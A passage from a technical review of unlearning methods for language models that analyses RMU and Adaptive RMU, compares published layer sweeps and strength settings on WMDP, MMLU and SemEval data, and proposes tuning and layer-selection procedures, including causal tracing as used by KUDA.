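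I think the three-layer update matters most of the three, because it makes shrinking activations a different kind of task from lengthening them. The trained layers can only add to the residual stream. To lengthen activations toward u, they can add the same vector, c·u, on every hazardous token. To shrink an activation of length 40, they have to add nearly its negative, which differs from token to token. A constant vector can cancel only the component that the forget-set activations share.

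The easy solution achieves little at depth. If the layers add c·u, with c at 6.5, to an activation of length 2 at right angles to u, its forget loss drops from 46 to 4. If the activation has length 40, the loss drops from 1,642 to 1,600. The reduction is 42 in both cases, but in the second nearly all of the loss remains, and a drift of only 0.5% in the retain-set activations would add as much to the total loss as the change removes.

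Partly shrinking an activation wouldn't make the answers much worse either. If the activation keeps its direction but loses half its length, the next layer rescales it and works with almost the same input as before.

None of the three always prevents unlearning at later layers, since Adaptive RMU lowers accuracy at many of them with the same α, 500 steps and three-layer window. They probably limit unlearning when the target requires shrinking the activations. Dang and colleagues held all three constant, so their results can't separate the effects. Varying each in turn at one late layer, with c kept at 6.5, would separate them.

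### Adaptive RMU

Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed length c with a multiple β of the activation's length in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left\lVert h_\ell(x_f) - \beta\,\lVert h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}(x_f)\rVert\,u\right\rVert^2$$

The retain loss is unchanged. The lengths can be computed once and stored, so the method takes no more compute to run than RMU. Dang and colleagues tried β = 2, 3, 5 and 10, and report results for β = 5.

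With β = 5 the target is always longer than the activation, so training never has to shrink anything. For activations of length 2 and 40, again at right angles to u and with α at 1200, the two methods compare as follows:

| Activation length | Setting | Target length | Forget loss at start | Forget loss after adding the target vector | Retain-set drift that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
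| 2 | c = 6.5 | 6.5 | 46 | 4 | 0.19 (9% of length) |
| 40 | c = 6.5 | 6.5 | 1,642 | 1,600 | 0.19 (0.5% of length) |
| 2 | β = 5 | 10 | 104 | 4 | 0.29 (14% of length) |
| 40 | β = 5 | 200 | 41,600 | 1,600 | 5.8 (14% of length) |

With a fixed c of 6.5, the target is more than three times as long as the first activation and a sixth as long as the second. With β = 5, each target is five times as long as the original activation.

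The last column suggests a second benefit, which Dang and colleagues don't discuss. Both losses grow with the square of the activation's length, so a single α gives the same balance between them at every depth. With a fixed c, that balance shifts toward the retain loss as activations get longer. This argument rests only on arithmetic and assumes that forget-set and retain-set activations are about equally long.

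On Zephyr at layers 3 to 10, Adaptive RMU lowered average accuracy by 13.1 points more than RMU did in biology and 3.6 points more in cybersecurity. At layers 11 to 31, the extra reductions were 15.6 and 9.6 points. The paper's overall figures of 14.3 and 6.6 are the midpoints between the two groups. Weighting by the number of layers gives about 14.9 and 7.9.

With layer 7 as the target, accuracy fell to 23.7% on biology and 26.5% on cybersecurity, both about what guessing would produce. RMU left accuracy at 28.8% on both. MMLU accuracy ended at 55.0%, compared with 56.8% for RMU.

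These comparisons favor the adaptive rule somewhat, because the baseline keeps c at 6.5 at every layer. The paper's own results show that this value is too small at layers 11 to 31. At layer 7, the adaptive rule lowers both WMDP and MMLU scores, but raising c in RMU does the same, so the improvement there may come from a stronger perturbation rather than from adapting the length to the activation. RMU with c tuned separately at each layer would have been a fairer baseline.

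The practical advantage of β is that it avoids this search, which would also have taken a lot of compute. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they still chose β by hand. Their claim to have cut the tuning by a factor equal to the number of layers holds only if one β suits every layer. At β = 5, targeting some layers of Yi-6B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B still barely reduced biology accuracy, so scaling the target to the activation doesn't make all layers equivalent.

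Two later projects used targets scaled in this way. Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used Adaptive RMU to remove creative texts, invented personal details and real documents from two OLMo models. They tuned only the choice of layers, settled on late ones, and came fourth on both leaderboards of an unlearning competition. Kaleem had more mixed results. RMU eventually met the limits on Qwen3, but on GPT-2 Small none of three configurations brought accuracy on the facts to be forgotten below 99% before the damage to ordinary text became too great.

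The three projects also measure length differently, so their multiples aren't comparable. Dang and colleagues define h as the average of a text's activations and use the length of h. Dosajh and Sanghi's formula uses the length of each token's activation vector, and Kaleem uses the mean of those lengths. When vectors point in different directions, the length of their average is less than the mean of their lengths. For instance, (3, 4) and (4, −3) each have length 5, but their average has a length of about 3.5. The same β therefore gives a weaker perturbation under Dang and colleagues' definition than under Kaleem's.

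### The derivation of c, and what it finds

Dang and colleagues also tried to derive the right c from the model's sensitivity to noise. With g again standing for the layers after the target layer, let ĥ be the average forget-set activation at that layer and ξ a noise vector added to it. The noise sensitivity is the relative change in what comes out:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lVert g(\hat h+\xi)-g(\hat h)\rVert^2}{\lVert g(\hat h)\rVert^2}$$

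RMU moves ĥ to c·u plus a small error ε, which amounts to adding the noise ξ = c·u + ε − ĥ. The paper then describes unlearning as making Φ as small as possible, and replaces g with a matrix J of its slopes at ĥ. The numerator becomes a quadratic in c:

$$c^2\lVert Ju\rVert^2 - 2c\,(Ju)^{\top}J(\hat h-\epsilon) + \lVert J(\hat h-\epsilon)\rVert^2$$

Setting its derivative with respect to c to zero gives

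$$c^{*} = \frac{\lVert J(\hat h-\epsilon)\rVert}{\lVert Ju\rVert}\,\cos\big(Ju,\;J(\hat h-\epsilon)\big)$$

The algebra is correct, but it appears to find the opposite of what RMU needs. Because the coefficient of c² is positive, the solution is the value of c that minimizes the change in the later layers' output when c·u replaces ĥ, whereas unlearning is supposed to change that output.

In the running example, suppose J leaves every vector unchanged, ε is zero, and ĥ is (1, 2, 2). The formula then gives c* = 2.2, where Φ is 0.46. At c = 6.5, the value that worked on Zephyr, Φ is 2.5, more than five times as high. For this simple J, c* can never exceed the length of ĥ, yet the paper advises making c larger than that length in practice.

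The formula relates the least disruptive c to a cosine that the model already has before anyone chooses a strength. It doesn't show that increasing c aligns the activations with u, although the paper also interprets it that way. The linear approximation is also doubtful here, since RMU's change to an activation can be longer than the activation itself.

Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to the average activation in several models and measured its effect at different depths. Sensitivity fell with depth, so they infer that later layers need stronger noise. The printed paper misstates this conclusion by recommending a "larger c" for both early and late layers. The slides give the intended version, with a smaller c for early layers and a larger c for late ones.

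Growth in activation length alone could produce this result. Noise that passes through the residual stream unchanged makes up a smaller share of the activations as they get longer, and Φ divides by the squared length of the output. So the noise experiment supports scaling c to the activation's length but adds little beyond the lengths themselves. Better evidence for scaling is that a fixed c fails where activations are longer than c, and a scaled target works at many of those layers.

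### Published values do not transfer

Part of the reason is that length has no common unit across models. Suppose someone doubled every vector that a transformer writes to its residual stream. The outputs would stay practically the same, because each layer rescales its input, but a c of 6.5 would now be half as strong. This is again reasoning from the architecture, but the tuned values vary as widely as it would lead one to expect:

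| Source | Model | Target layer | Material to forget | c | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Zephyr-7B | 7 | Hazardous knowledge | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Li and colleagues | Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | Hazardous knowledge | 300 | 1,600 |
| Li and colleagues | Yi-34B | 15 | Hazardous knowledge | 300 | 350 |
| *REVS* | Llama-3-8B | 7 | Social security numbers | 1 | 1 |
| *REVS* | Llama-3-8B | 7 | Email addresses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
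| *REVS* | GPT-J-6B | 7 | Social security numbers | 1,000 | 100 |
| *REVS* | GPT-J-6B | 7 | Email addresses | 0.161 | 329 |

In *REVS*, c ranges from 0.161 to 1,000, a factor of more than 6,000. Differences between models can't fully explain this range, since c changes a thousandfold between the two kinds of string on Llama-3-8B alone.

However, these four settings are poor recommendations. The researchers had modified RMU to target single tokens, and they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data at the same time. Even after tuning, RMU scored between 12 and 18 out of 100 on their combined measure of forgetting and precision for these four tasks, while their own method scored between 62 and 90. Since even the best settings worked badly, they may have ranked first by chance.

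*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) uses more moderate values, again for layer 7. To remove knowledge tested by MMLU, it sets c to 10 and weights the retain loss 8 times as heavily as the forget loss. For a dataset called Years, it sets c to 15 and weights the retain loss 4 times as heavily.

A setting can also fail to transfer between forget sets on the same model. Dang and colleagues used Adaptive RMU to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr, keeping the other settings from their WMDP experiment. At layer 7, accuracy on economics fell from 58.0% to 27.0%, and accuracy on law and physics also dropped to about chance. But accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects fell from 58.9% to 39.4%, far more than the three-point loss on MMLU in the WMDP experiment.

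Even so, the original value is still used as a default. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) sets the strength to 6.5 at layer 7 and updates layers 5 to 7, the same settings used for Zephyr two years earlier.

### A tuning procedure

No one has published a tested recipe for choosing the strength c and the retain weight α together. The following procedure draws on the evidence above, but its starting values for α are extrapolated from a single model. Hager and colleagues tune the target layer, the trained layers and c independently. However, c and α are better tuned together, because a longer target increases the forget loss, so the same α has less effect.

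1. Fix the limits before the first run. Kaleem, whose questions had 12 possible answers, required accuracy of at most 15% on the forgotten facts and at least 80% of the original accuracy on the retained ones. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 20%. For WMDP, the equivalents would be accuracy close to 25% and a maximum loss on MMLU.
2. Run a few hundred forget texts through the original model and record the length of each token's activation at the target layer. Look at the spread as well as the mean, since a few very long activations can dominate an average. If there are any, use the median or leave those tokens out. Kaleem applied the forget loss only at the last token of the prompt and at the answer, after a version without this restriction failed.
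3. Set c to 2, 3, 5 and 10 times the typical length. This is the search for β, and it works equally well in code that accepts only a fixed c.
4. Choose a starting α for each multiple. At the outset the forget loss is about (1 + β²) times the squared length of the activation, so doubling β from 5 to 10 makes it nearly four times as large. Taking α = 1200 at β = 5 as the reference, the same balance requires about 230 at β = 2, 460 at β = 3 and 4,700 at β = 10. Then try a third and three times each value. That makes 12 runs per layer.
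5. During training, track the length of the forget-set activations, their cosine with u, and the drift on retain texts that training doesn't use. A slow start isn't a failure, since the lengths in Yi-34B took about 200 updates to rise. If they are still flat after 500, train for longer before changing anything else, then lower α. If MMLU falls while WMDP is still high, raise α.
6. Save checkpoints often, and keep the earliest one in each run that meets all the limits. Among the runs that have one, prefer the smallest β, because a larger push tends to cost more general knowledge.
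7. Repeat the chosen setting with new random seeds and report the ones that fail. Kaleem chose the learning rate on one seed and excluded any later seed that missed the limits, without retuning it. On GPT-2, one of three NPO seeds missed them under settings that worked for the other two.

With 12 runs and many checkpoints per run, some checkpoints will score close to 25% by luck, so it is safer to choose the setting on one half of the WMDP questions and report accuracy on the other half.

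## Choosing one layer by trying them all

A layer sweep runs the whole unlearning procedure once for each candidate target layer, starting from the original model each time. The developer measures what each model has forgotten and what it has kept, then applies a rule to choose one. This doesn't require a theory of what the layers do, but it does require a full training run for every candidate.

Li and colleagues chose RMU's original layers by searching from the third layer to the last. They settled on early ones, layer 7 for two of their models and layer 15 for Yi-34B. They didn't publish a layer-by-layer table, so it is hard to tell how much better these layers were than the others. Layer 7 has since become a default. *Forget What Comes Next* uses it on every benchmark and tries other layers (6, 11 and 15) only on TOFU.

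### The sweeps on three models

Dang and colleagues published scores for every layer from 3 to 31 of three models, using Adaptive RMU with β = 5 and the other settings described earlier. Each cell gives percent accuracy on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and MMLU, in that order.

| Target layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 64.8 / 41.1 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 43.9 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 44.1 / 58.7 |
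| 3 | 65.0 / 40.7 / 60.1 | 46.4 / 32.5 / 60.7 | 28.0 / 42.1 / 54.5 |
| 4 | 49.9 / 40.5 / 57.7 | 45.3 / 25.5 / 60.2 | 28.9 / 41.9 / 57.2 |
| 5 | 35.2 / 37.7 / 59.4 | 28.2 / 24.5 / 59.7 | 27.6 / 24.8 / 54.9 |
| 6 | 27.8 / 28.1 / 51.4 | 27.8 / 27.6 / 60.7 | 27.5 / 26.8 / 55.8 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 25.5 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 26.8 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 39.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 27.3 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 26.6 / 47.3 |
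| 9 | 26.2 / 25.6 / 56.8 | 36.0 / 26.3 / 59.6 | 25.7 / 26.4 / 53.0 |
| 10 | 27.1 / 23.9 / 53.7 | 65.1 / 32.5 / 61.8 | 26.1 / 26.7 / 47.4 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 26.1 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 32.3 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 25.7 / 35.1 |
| 12 | 27.1 / 23.6 / 49.3 | 62.8 / 34.1 / 61.5 | 31.4 / 26.5 / 54.5 |
| 13 | 26.0 / 24.3 / 57.0 | 65.2 / 35.2 / 61.5 | 37.7 / 25.8 / 55.9 |
| 14 | 25.4 / 24.2 / 55.6 | 59.6 / 29.9 / 61.8 | 35.6 / 31.6 / 51.5 |
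| 15 | 27.2 / 24.0 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 28.3 / 60.9 | 25.4 / 26.7 / 44.9 |
| 16 | 34.8 / 25.5 / 53.3 | 41.4 / 27.8 / 61.1 | 35.0 / 27.9 / 57.3 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 28.0 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 27.5 / 56.7 |
| 18 | 32.2 / 24.4 / 52.1 | 35.2 / 33.5 / 61.3 | 56.4 / 38.9 / 56.8 |
| 19 | 27.1 / 24.3 / 56.7 | 41.1 / 28.6 / 61.3 | 38.4 / 26.5 / 56.2 |
| 20 | 31.9 / 24.5 / 58.2 | 60.8 / 39.0 / 61.9 | 45.7 / 26.7 / 57.6 |
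| 21 | 41.0 / 26.7 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 28.6 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 26.6 / 58.1 |
| 22 | 53.4 / 29.8 / 59.4 | 59.3 / 31.7 / 61.7 | 52.0 / 27.4 / 58.3 |
| 23 | 50.4 / 33.9 / 59.6 | 54.6 / 35.5 / 61.2 | 52.4 / 27.7 / 58.1 |
| 24 | 53.2 / 36.2 / 59.7 | 56.7 / 36.9 / 61.5 | 61.1 / 38.9 / 58.2 |
| 25 | 39.2 / 34.3 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 45.5 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 43.9 / 58.6 |
| 26 | 46.0 / 34.6 / 59.7 | 62.2 / 44.8 / 61.7 | 62.2 / 43.4 / 58.7 |
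| 27 | 39.0 / 31.4 / 59.4 | 70.0 / 44.4 / 62.0 | 63.2 / 43.7 / 58.6 |
| 28 | 42.5 / 30.4 / 59.4 | 69.9 / 43.5 / 61.9 | 66.3 / 43.8 / 58.7 |
| 29 | 41.6 / 39.6 / 59.5 | 69.9 / 44.4 / 61.5 | 61.9 / 44.0 / 58.4 |
| 30 | 40.5 / 40.8 / 59.7 | 67.0 / 43.6 / 61.5 | 61.0 / 42.5 / 58.3 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 40.6 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 43.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 43.4 / 58.2 |

Dang and colleagues see a clear trend of early layers working better, which holds for Llama and Mistral. Averaged over layers 3–10, 11–20 and 21–31, biology accuracy after unlearning is 39%, 51% and 62% for Llama, and 27%, 36% and 59% for Mistral. For Yi it is 40%, 29% and 47%, so the middle layers did best. In the 33 runs on layers 21–31, MMLU never fell by more than 1.2 points, but biology accuracy stayed above 50% in 24 of them.

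The scores also jump between neighbouring layers. Yi's biology accuracy is 26.1% with layer 7 as the target, 63.3% with layer 8 and 26.2% with layer 9. These three runs trained layers 5–7, 6–8 and 7–9, so the run that failed shared two of its three trained layers with each of the runs that worked. A chance failure in that run seems more likely than a property of layer 8 that matters so much. Llama's runs fail at all four layers from 10 to 13, where biology accuracy stays between 62.8% and 65.2%, although cybersecurity accuracy loses roughly half its margin over chance. Four failures in a row seem more likely to reflect a real feature of the model at that depth, at least with β at 5. Repeating both sets of runs with new seeds would test these guesses.

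Dang and colleagues also tried every layer in their experiment on Zephyr with retain texts close to the forget set, and the results changed abruptly between layers. At 26 of the 29 layers, biology accuracy stayed within two points of the original 63.7%. At layers 6 and 10 it fell below 30%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30%. The results at layer 8 were in between. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern for ordinary RMU on Llama-3-8B, where most combinations of settings either left the model unaffected or seriously damaged it.

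A coarse sweep is risky when results are this uneven. Someone who tried every fourth layer of Yi, starting at layer 4, would get biology scores of 49.9%, 63.3% and 27.1% from the first three runs and might conclude that early layers don't work.

### From scores to a choice

Suppose we choose the layer with the lowest average of the two WMDP scores, among layers where MMLU falls by at most 2 points. For Llama, this means an MMLU score of at least 60.0%. Layer 5 has the lowest WMDP average (26.4%), but its MMLU score is 59.7%, so it doesn't qualify. Layers 6 and 7 both qualify, with WMDP averages of 27.7% and 28.1%, so we choose layer 6.

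The same calculation with other limits gives the following choices, with the WMDP average in brackets:

| MMLU points allowed to be lost | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 (33.9) | 17 (31.8) | 21 (34.3) |
| 2 | 20 (28.2) | 6 (27.7) | 17 (27.5) |
| 3 | 13 (25.2) | 5 (26.4) | 7 (26.3) |
| 4 | 13 (25.2) | 5 (26.4) | 5 (26.2) |

So whether to follow the usual advice and use early layers depends on how much MMLU loss is acceptable. A developer who can accept a loss of only 1 point would choose layer 17 or later in all three models and get weaker forgetting. If a loss of 4 points is acceptable, the best layer is 5 for Llama and Mistral but 13 for Yi.

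Small differences in the scores could change some of these choices. Mistral's layer 17 is exactly at the 2-point limit, but the published scores are rounded, so its true loss could be slightly over. If layer 17 were excluded, the rule would choose layer 16, whose WMDP average is 31.5%. Layer 18, the other neighbour of layer 17, leaves the biology score at 56.4%. Llama's layer 6 is a safer choice because layers 5 and 7 give similar results. This agreement is weaker evidence than a repeated run would be, because neighbouring runs share most of their trained layers.

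The average can also be misleading. At the 4-point limit, Mistral's layer 5 has a lower average than layer 7 by 0.1 points, but only because its cybersecurity score is 24.8%, and a score slightly below chance doesn't mean better forgetting. If every score under 25% counts as 25%, the two layers tie, and layer 7 keeps 0.8 points more on MMLU. An average can hide a failure in one domain too. Mistral's layer 4 lowers the biology score to 28.9% but leaves cybersecurity at 41.9%, so it makes sense to set a maximum score for each domain as well.

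Other rules combine forgetting and retention in a single number. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) selects settings by the harmonic mean of a memorization score and a utility score. This avoids a sharp cutoff like the one at Mistral's layer 17, but the developer no longer directly sets how much general knowledge may be lost.

### A sweep on personal data

The SemEval-2025 competition entry by Dosajh and Sanghi is the main counterexample to the advice about early layers. The material to forget included invented biographies with phone numbers, social security numbers and addresses. Dosajh and Sanghi compared all 14 windows of three consecutive layers in OLMo-1B, which has 16 layers. Layers 12 to 14 (counting from 0) worked best. They conclude that factual knowledge of this kind is easier to unlearn from later layers, whereas hazardous knowledge requires deeper contextual understanding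 and is easier to unlearn from earlier ones.

The competition's final score was the average of a task score, a privacy score and MMLU accuracy. The task score combined twelve measurements of how well the model forgot the forget set and remembered the retain set. The privacy score measured whether an attacker could use the model's loss on a text to tell if the text had been in the training data. This score is 1 if the attacker can only guess, and 0 if the attacker is always right.

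| Layers | Task score | Privacy score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 8–10 | 0.631 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.419 |
| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 11–13 | 0.582 | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.442 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

MMLU was between 0.229 and 0.265 for all 14 windows, which is close to guessing, so it could hardly affect the choice. The late layers had the highest final score because of the privacy score. Layers 5 to 7 had the best task score, and they would still have been best if the final score had averaged only the task score and MMLU. A model that no longer works can also have a high privacy score. On the larger OLMo-7B, for example, gradient ascent had a privacy score of 0.912 and a task score of zero.

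The result also doesn't seem to carry over to that larger model. Dosajh and Sanghi ran their layer experiments only on the 1B model but name layers 24 to 26 as ideal for the 7B one. Their table lists a privacy score of 0.872 and a final score of 0.376 for the 7B model, but the three numbers averaged to get the final score have a mean of 0.581. The final score would be correct if 0.872 is the attacker's raw success measure (the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing). The competition's formula converts that to a privacy score of 0.256, which brings the average to 0.376. If this reading is right, the late layers did poorly in the 7B model on the privacy measure that had favoured them in the 1B model.

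The experiment shows that the best layer can depend on which failure matters most. It is weak evidence that facts and hazardous knowledge are stored at different depths, because the model, the retain set and the scoring all differed from those in the WMDP experiments.

### The cost of searching layer and strength together

The best layer may depend on the strength. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* searched layers 3 to 17 of Llama-3-8B, kept most of RMU's other settings at their defaults, and selected layer 3. In the Adaptive RMU sweep, using layer 3 of the same model left biology accuracy at 46.4%. The two projects used different methods, but one would expect a fixed c to favor the earliest layer, because it is too small for the longer activations deeper in the model.

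Searching the layer and the strength together multiplies the number of runs. The tuning procedure in the previous section takes 12 runs per layer, so applying it to layers 3 to 31 would take 348 runs for a single seed. Hager and colleagues also tune which subsets of parameters to train, and each additional choice like this multiplies the total again.

In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed unlearning runs on the TOFU 10% split. With Llama-3.2-3B, one run of gradient difference or NPO took 18 to 31 minutes, so 348 runs would take four to eight days. A full evaluation took under 4 minutes, and a single metric took about 7 seconds. They didn't time RMU, which may be faster because it stops at the target layer.

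Yang and colleagues found that the training loss changed steadily in one direction while test performance first improved and then got worse, so watching the loss can't replace evaluation. Since evaluating takes little compute compared with training, it is better to test many checkpoints from each run. They also propose averaging the weights of the original model and two unlearned ones in different proportions, so that each new candidate needs evaluation but no further training. They report that this made choosing settings 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient, though they did not try it on RMU.

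Most researchers run a smaller search. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, for example, tries seven values of c at each of three layers (6, 11 and 16) of a small Llama model, or 21 combinations in all. The Yi and Llama sweeps show that a search of only three layers can easily miss a good layer or land on a bad one.

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new setting based on the results so far. For RMU, it searched layers 4 to 12, values of c from 0.5 to 10, both loss weights and the learning rate, in 50 trials on Llama-3.2-1B. The search selected layer 4 with c = 4.39. These settings were then used on Llama-3.1-8B, which has twice as many layers, with only the learning rate retuned. RMU scored 85.9 out of 100 for forgetting minus damage to the retain set, compared with 43.0 for NPO. Earlier work had ranked RMU below several methods of NPO's type. The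 researchers attribute the difference to tuning and warn that a badly chosen layer alone can change the score significantly.

This is good evidence that careful tuning can rescue RMU, but much weaker evidence that layer 4 is the best choice. Layer 4 was the lowest layer in the search, so an earlier one might have done better. The researchers also did not test whether layer 4 of the small model corresponds to layer 4 of the large one.

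Tuning one setting at a time takes fewer runs than trying every combination, because the numbers of values tried are added instead of multiplied. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) tunes its own method this way, varying one setting with the other at its default, then varying the second with the first fixed at its best value. But the first sweep can discard a layer that would have worked at another strength, as may be true of Llama's layers 10 to 13.

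### How far a single run can be trusted

Part of the noise comes from the limited number of questions. For a model near chance, the average of the two WMDP scores has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. For Yi at the 4-point limit, layers 13, 19, 7 and 9 have averages between 25.2% and 25.9%, so the sweep doesn't show which of them is best, even though they are up to 12 layers apart.

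That margin doesn't include variation between training runs. A new seed changes the random vector and can change the order of the texts, but Dang and colleagues report only one set of scores per layer, with no spread across seeds. If Yi's result at layer 8 was due to an unlucky run, changing the seed can change the score by more than 35 points.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated unlearning on Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds. The results were close for the first few steps, then steadily diverged. If RMU behaves the same way, a single run becomes less reliable as training gets longer, and a sweep with one seed per layer is least reliable for the layers where unlearning takes longest.

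In image classification, *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that results typically varied more with the seed used to train the original model than with the seed used for unlearning. Pretraining Llama again to check a layer choice is impractical, so the results of a sweep on a released model may not hold for other models with the same architecture. On TOFU, researchers fine-tune the starting model themselves, so they can repeat the sweep on several starting models.

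### Choosing and reporting on the same questions

Using the same questions to choose the layer and to report the final score also tends to make that score too low. Suppose unlearning at any of ten layers would give a score of 26% if WMDP had unlimited questions. The measured scores would still differ by chance, and if their errors were independent, the lowest would be about 1.2 points too low on average. The real figure may be smaller because all ten scores come from the same questions, so their errors are not fully independent, but differences between seeds add to it.

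A bias of this size doesn't cast doubt on a fall from 67% to 27%, but it matters when the claim is that accuracy has reached chance or that one method beats another by a point. In such a comparison, the method tried with more settings has more chances at a lucky score. A layer that narrowly passes the limit on damage, like Mistral's layer 17, may also have passed by luck.

This practice is common. Li and colleagues plot their hyperparameter search runs by accuracy on WMDP and MMLU, the same benchmarks they use to report success. Picking a layer from the Dang tables and quoting its score from the same row, as in the worked example above, is another instance.

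Choosing a layer by a measure other than the final evaluation helps only if the two measures agree. *Learning What to Forget* tunes with a cheap test of how much of an answer the model still reproduces word for word, because its final evaluation uses a language model as a judge and costs about 180 dollars per pass. On Llama-3.2-1B, two methods scored almost the same on the cheap test (0.712 and 0.717), but the judge gave them 35.4 and 78.1 out of 100. Tuning on separate questions scored in the same way as the final evaluation avoids this problem. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* does this for one benchmark, using three held-out identities.

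### A procedure for the sweep

The following procedure puts these precautions together. The numbers of runs are a compromise between cost and noise, not tested values.

1. Split the WMDP questions into two halves within each topic, and the MMLU questions within each subject. Use one half for every choice and leave the other unscored until the end.
2. Write down the rule before the first run. Set the largest acceptable MMLU loss and a maximum score for each WMDP domain, and count scores below 25% as 25%.
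3. Run Adaptive RMU once at every layer from the third to the last, with β at 5. For a model with 32 layers numbered from 0, that makes 29 runs.
4. Repeat any layer whose result is far from those of both its neighbours. Yi's layer 8 would qualify.
5. Keep about five layers. Half of WMDP measures the average only to within about 2.2 points, so treat layers closer together than that as tied. Include any that miss the MMLU limit by less than a point.
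6. Run each of the five with two new seeds. Drop a layer if any of its seeds fails to forget or clearly exceeds the MMLU limit, since the developer will eventually have to release a single run.
7. Tune the strength and the retain weight at the best two layers, with 12 runs each. If the results are still tied, prefer the layer with the higher MMLU score, then the one whose neighbours also did well.
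8. Run the chosen setting with three new seeds, score all three models once on the unused half, and report every result. If they miss the limits, report that too, because going back to choose another layer would turn the unused half into a second selection set.

Without the repeats in step 4, this takes 66 runs, less than a fifth of the 348 needed to try every combination once.

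## Choosing the layer by measuring the model

Measuring the model before unlearning could reduce the training runs needed for a layer sweep, if the measurements show where the model retrieves the unwanted knowledge. LUNAR, for example, uses the layer that best elicits refusals. Other methods measure which layers contribute most to correct answers, or at what depth each answer forms.

### Causal tracing

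Causal tracing damages a model's input, repairs one part of its internal computation, and checks whether the correct answer comes back. Kevin Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to study how language models recall facts. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is located in", which the model should complete with "Seattle":

1. Run the prompt normally. Save the output of every attention and feed-forward part at every token, and record the probability of "Seattle".
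2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace one part's output at one token with the output saved in step 1. Record how far the probability recovers.

Suppose the probability is 0.60 in the normal run and 0.05 in the noisy one, and restoring the feed-forward output of layer 5 at one token brings it up to 0.20. The effect of that restoration is 0.15. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, average this difference over B prompts of T tokens each to get a layer's causal effect:

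$$\text{CE}_\ell = \frac{1}{B\,T}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(P^{\text{restored}}_{b,i,\ell} - P^{\text{noisy}}_{b}\right)$$

They score feed-forward parts separately from attention because they think feed-forward parts store facts while attention gathers context. A score for the whole layer would mix the two. One of their experiments supports training only the feed-forward weights. When they also trained some of the attention weights in Zephyr-7B, MMLU accuracy dropped to 33.1%, and biology accuracy on WMDP ended at 41.4% instead of 29.9%.

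Tracing takes hours, so they do it once per model, with 1,000 general factual statements, and reuse the scores for every forget set. To check that this is reasonable, they also traced questions about Harry Potter and about BBC news. The high scores were mainly in the early layers each time.

### How KUDA turns scores into layers

KUDA takes the ten layers with the highest feed-forward scores and sorts them by depth. Starting with the sixth in that order, it checks four consecutive layers of the model, namely that layer, the one before it and the two after it. If at least three of the four are in the top ten, KUDA trains all four. Otherwise it moves to the next layer in the list. In the model that Fang and colleagues use for their ablations (apparently Zephyr), this rule selects layers 6 to 9.

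Layers 3 to 6 score highest, but training them removed little of the knowledge and severely damaged general ability. Layers 10 to 12 can also score highly, and training them was also very damaging. The researchers speculate that the lowest layers handle features every task needs, and that layers 10 to 12 sit where the model switches from retrieving facts to combining them.

KUDA chooses layers using both their scores and the results of earlier unlearning runs. The scores narrow the choice to a high-scoring region. KUDA then starts from the middle of the list because the earlier runs had shown that layers at either end of that region work badly.

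The boundary of the good region is also surprisingly sharp. Layers 4 to 9 worked consistently well, but the window from 3 to 6 did worse, even though three of its four layers are in that range. Repeated runs would help confirm this, especially since the paper reports that identical settings can give different results on different GPUs.

RMU's default for Zephyr trains layers 5 to 7, and Dang and colleagues found that RMU works with target layers 3 to 10. Tracing therefore leads to roughly the region that sweeps had already found. This is mildly encouraging for using tracing on a new model, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the selection rule came from similar experiments.

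### KUDA's objective and results

KUDA has no target vector. It trains the activation at the last selected layer to point away from its original direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(1-\cos(h_\ell,\,h_\ell^{\text{frozen}})\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting unrelated to the β of Adaptive RMU. The cosine does not depend on vector length, so there is no coefficient c to choose.

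With β at 1, the loss is 1.39 for an unchanged activation, 0.63 for one at right angles to the original and 0.25 for one pointing the opposite way. Training therefore keeps pushing the activation past a right angle, although Fang and colleagues describe the aim as bringing the cosine from 1 to 0. The push weakens more when β is larger. At a right angle, the slope of the loss with respect to the cosine is still 95% of its initial value if β is 0.1, but only 24% if β is 2. This explains why smaller values of β caused more forgetting in their experiments and did more damage to general knowledge.
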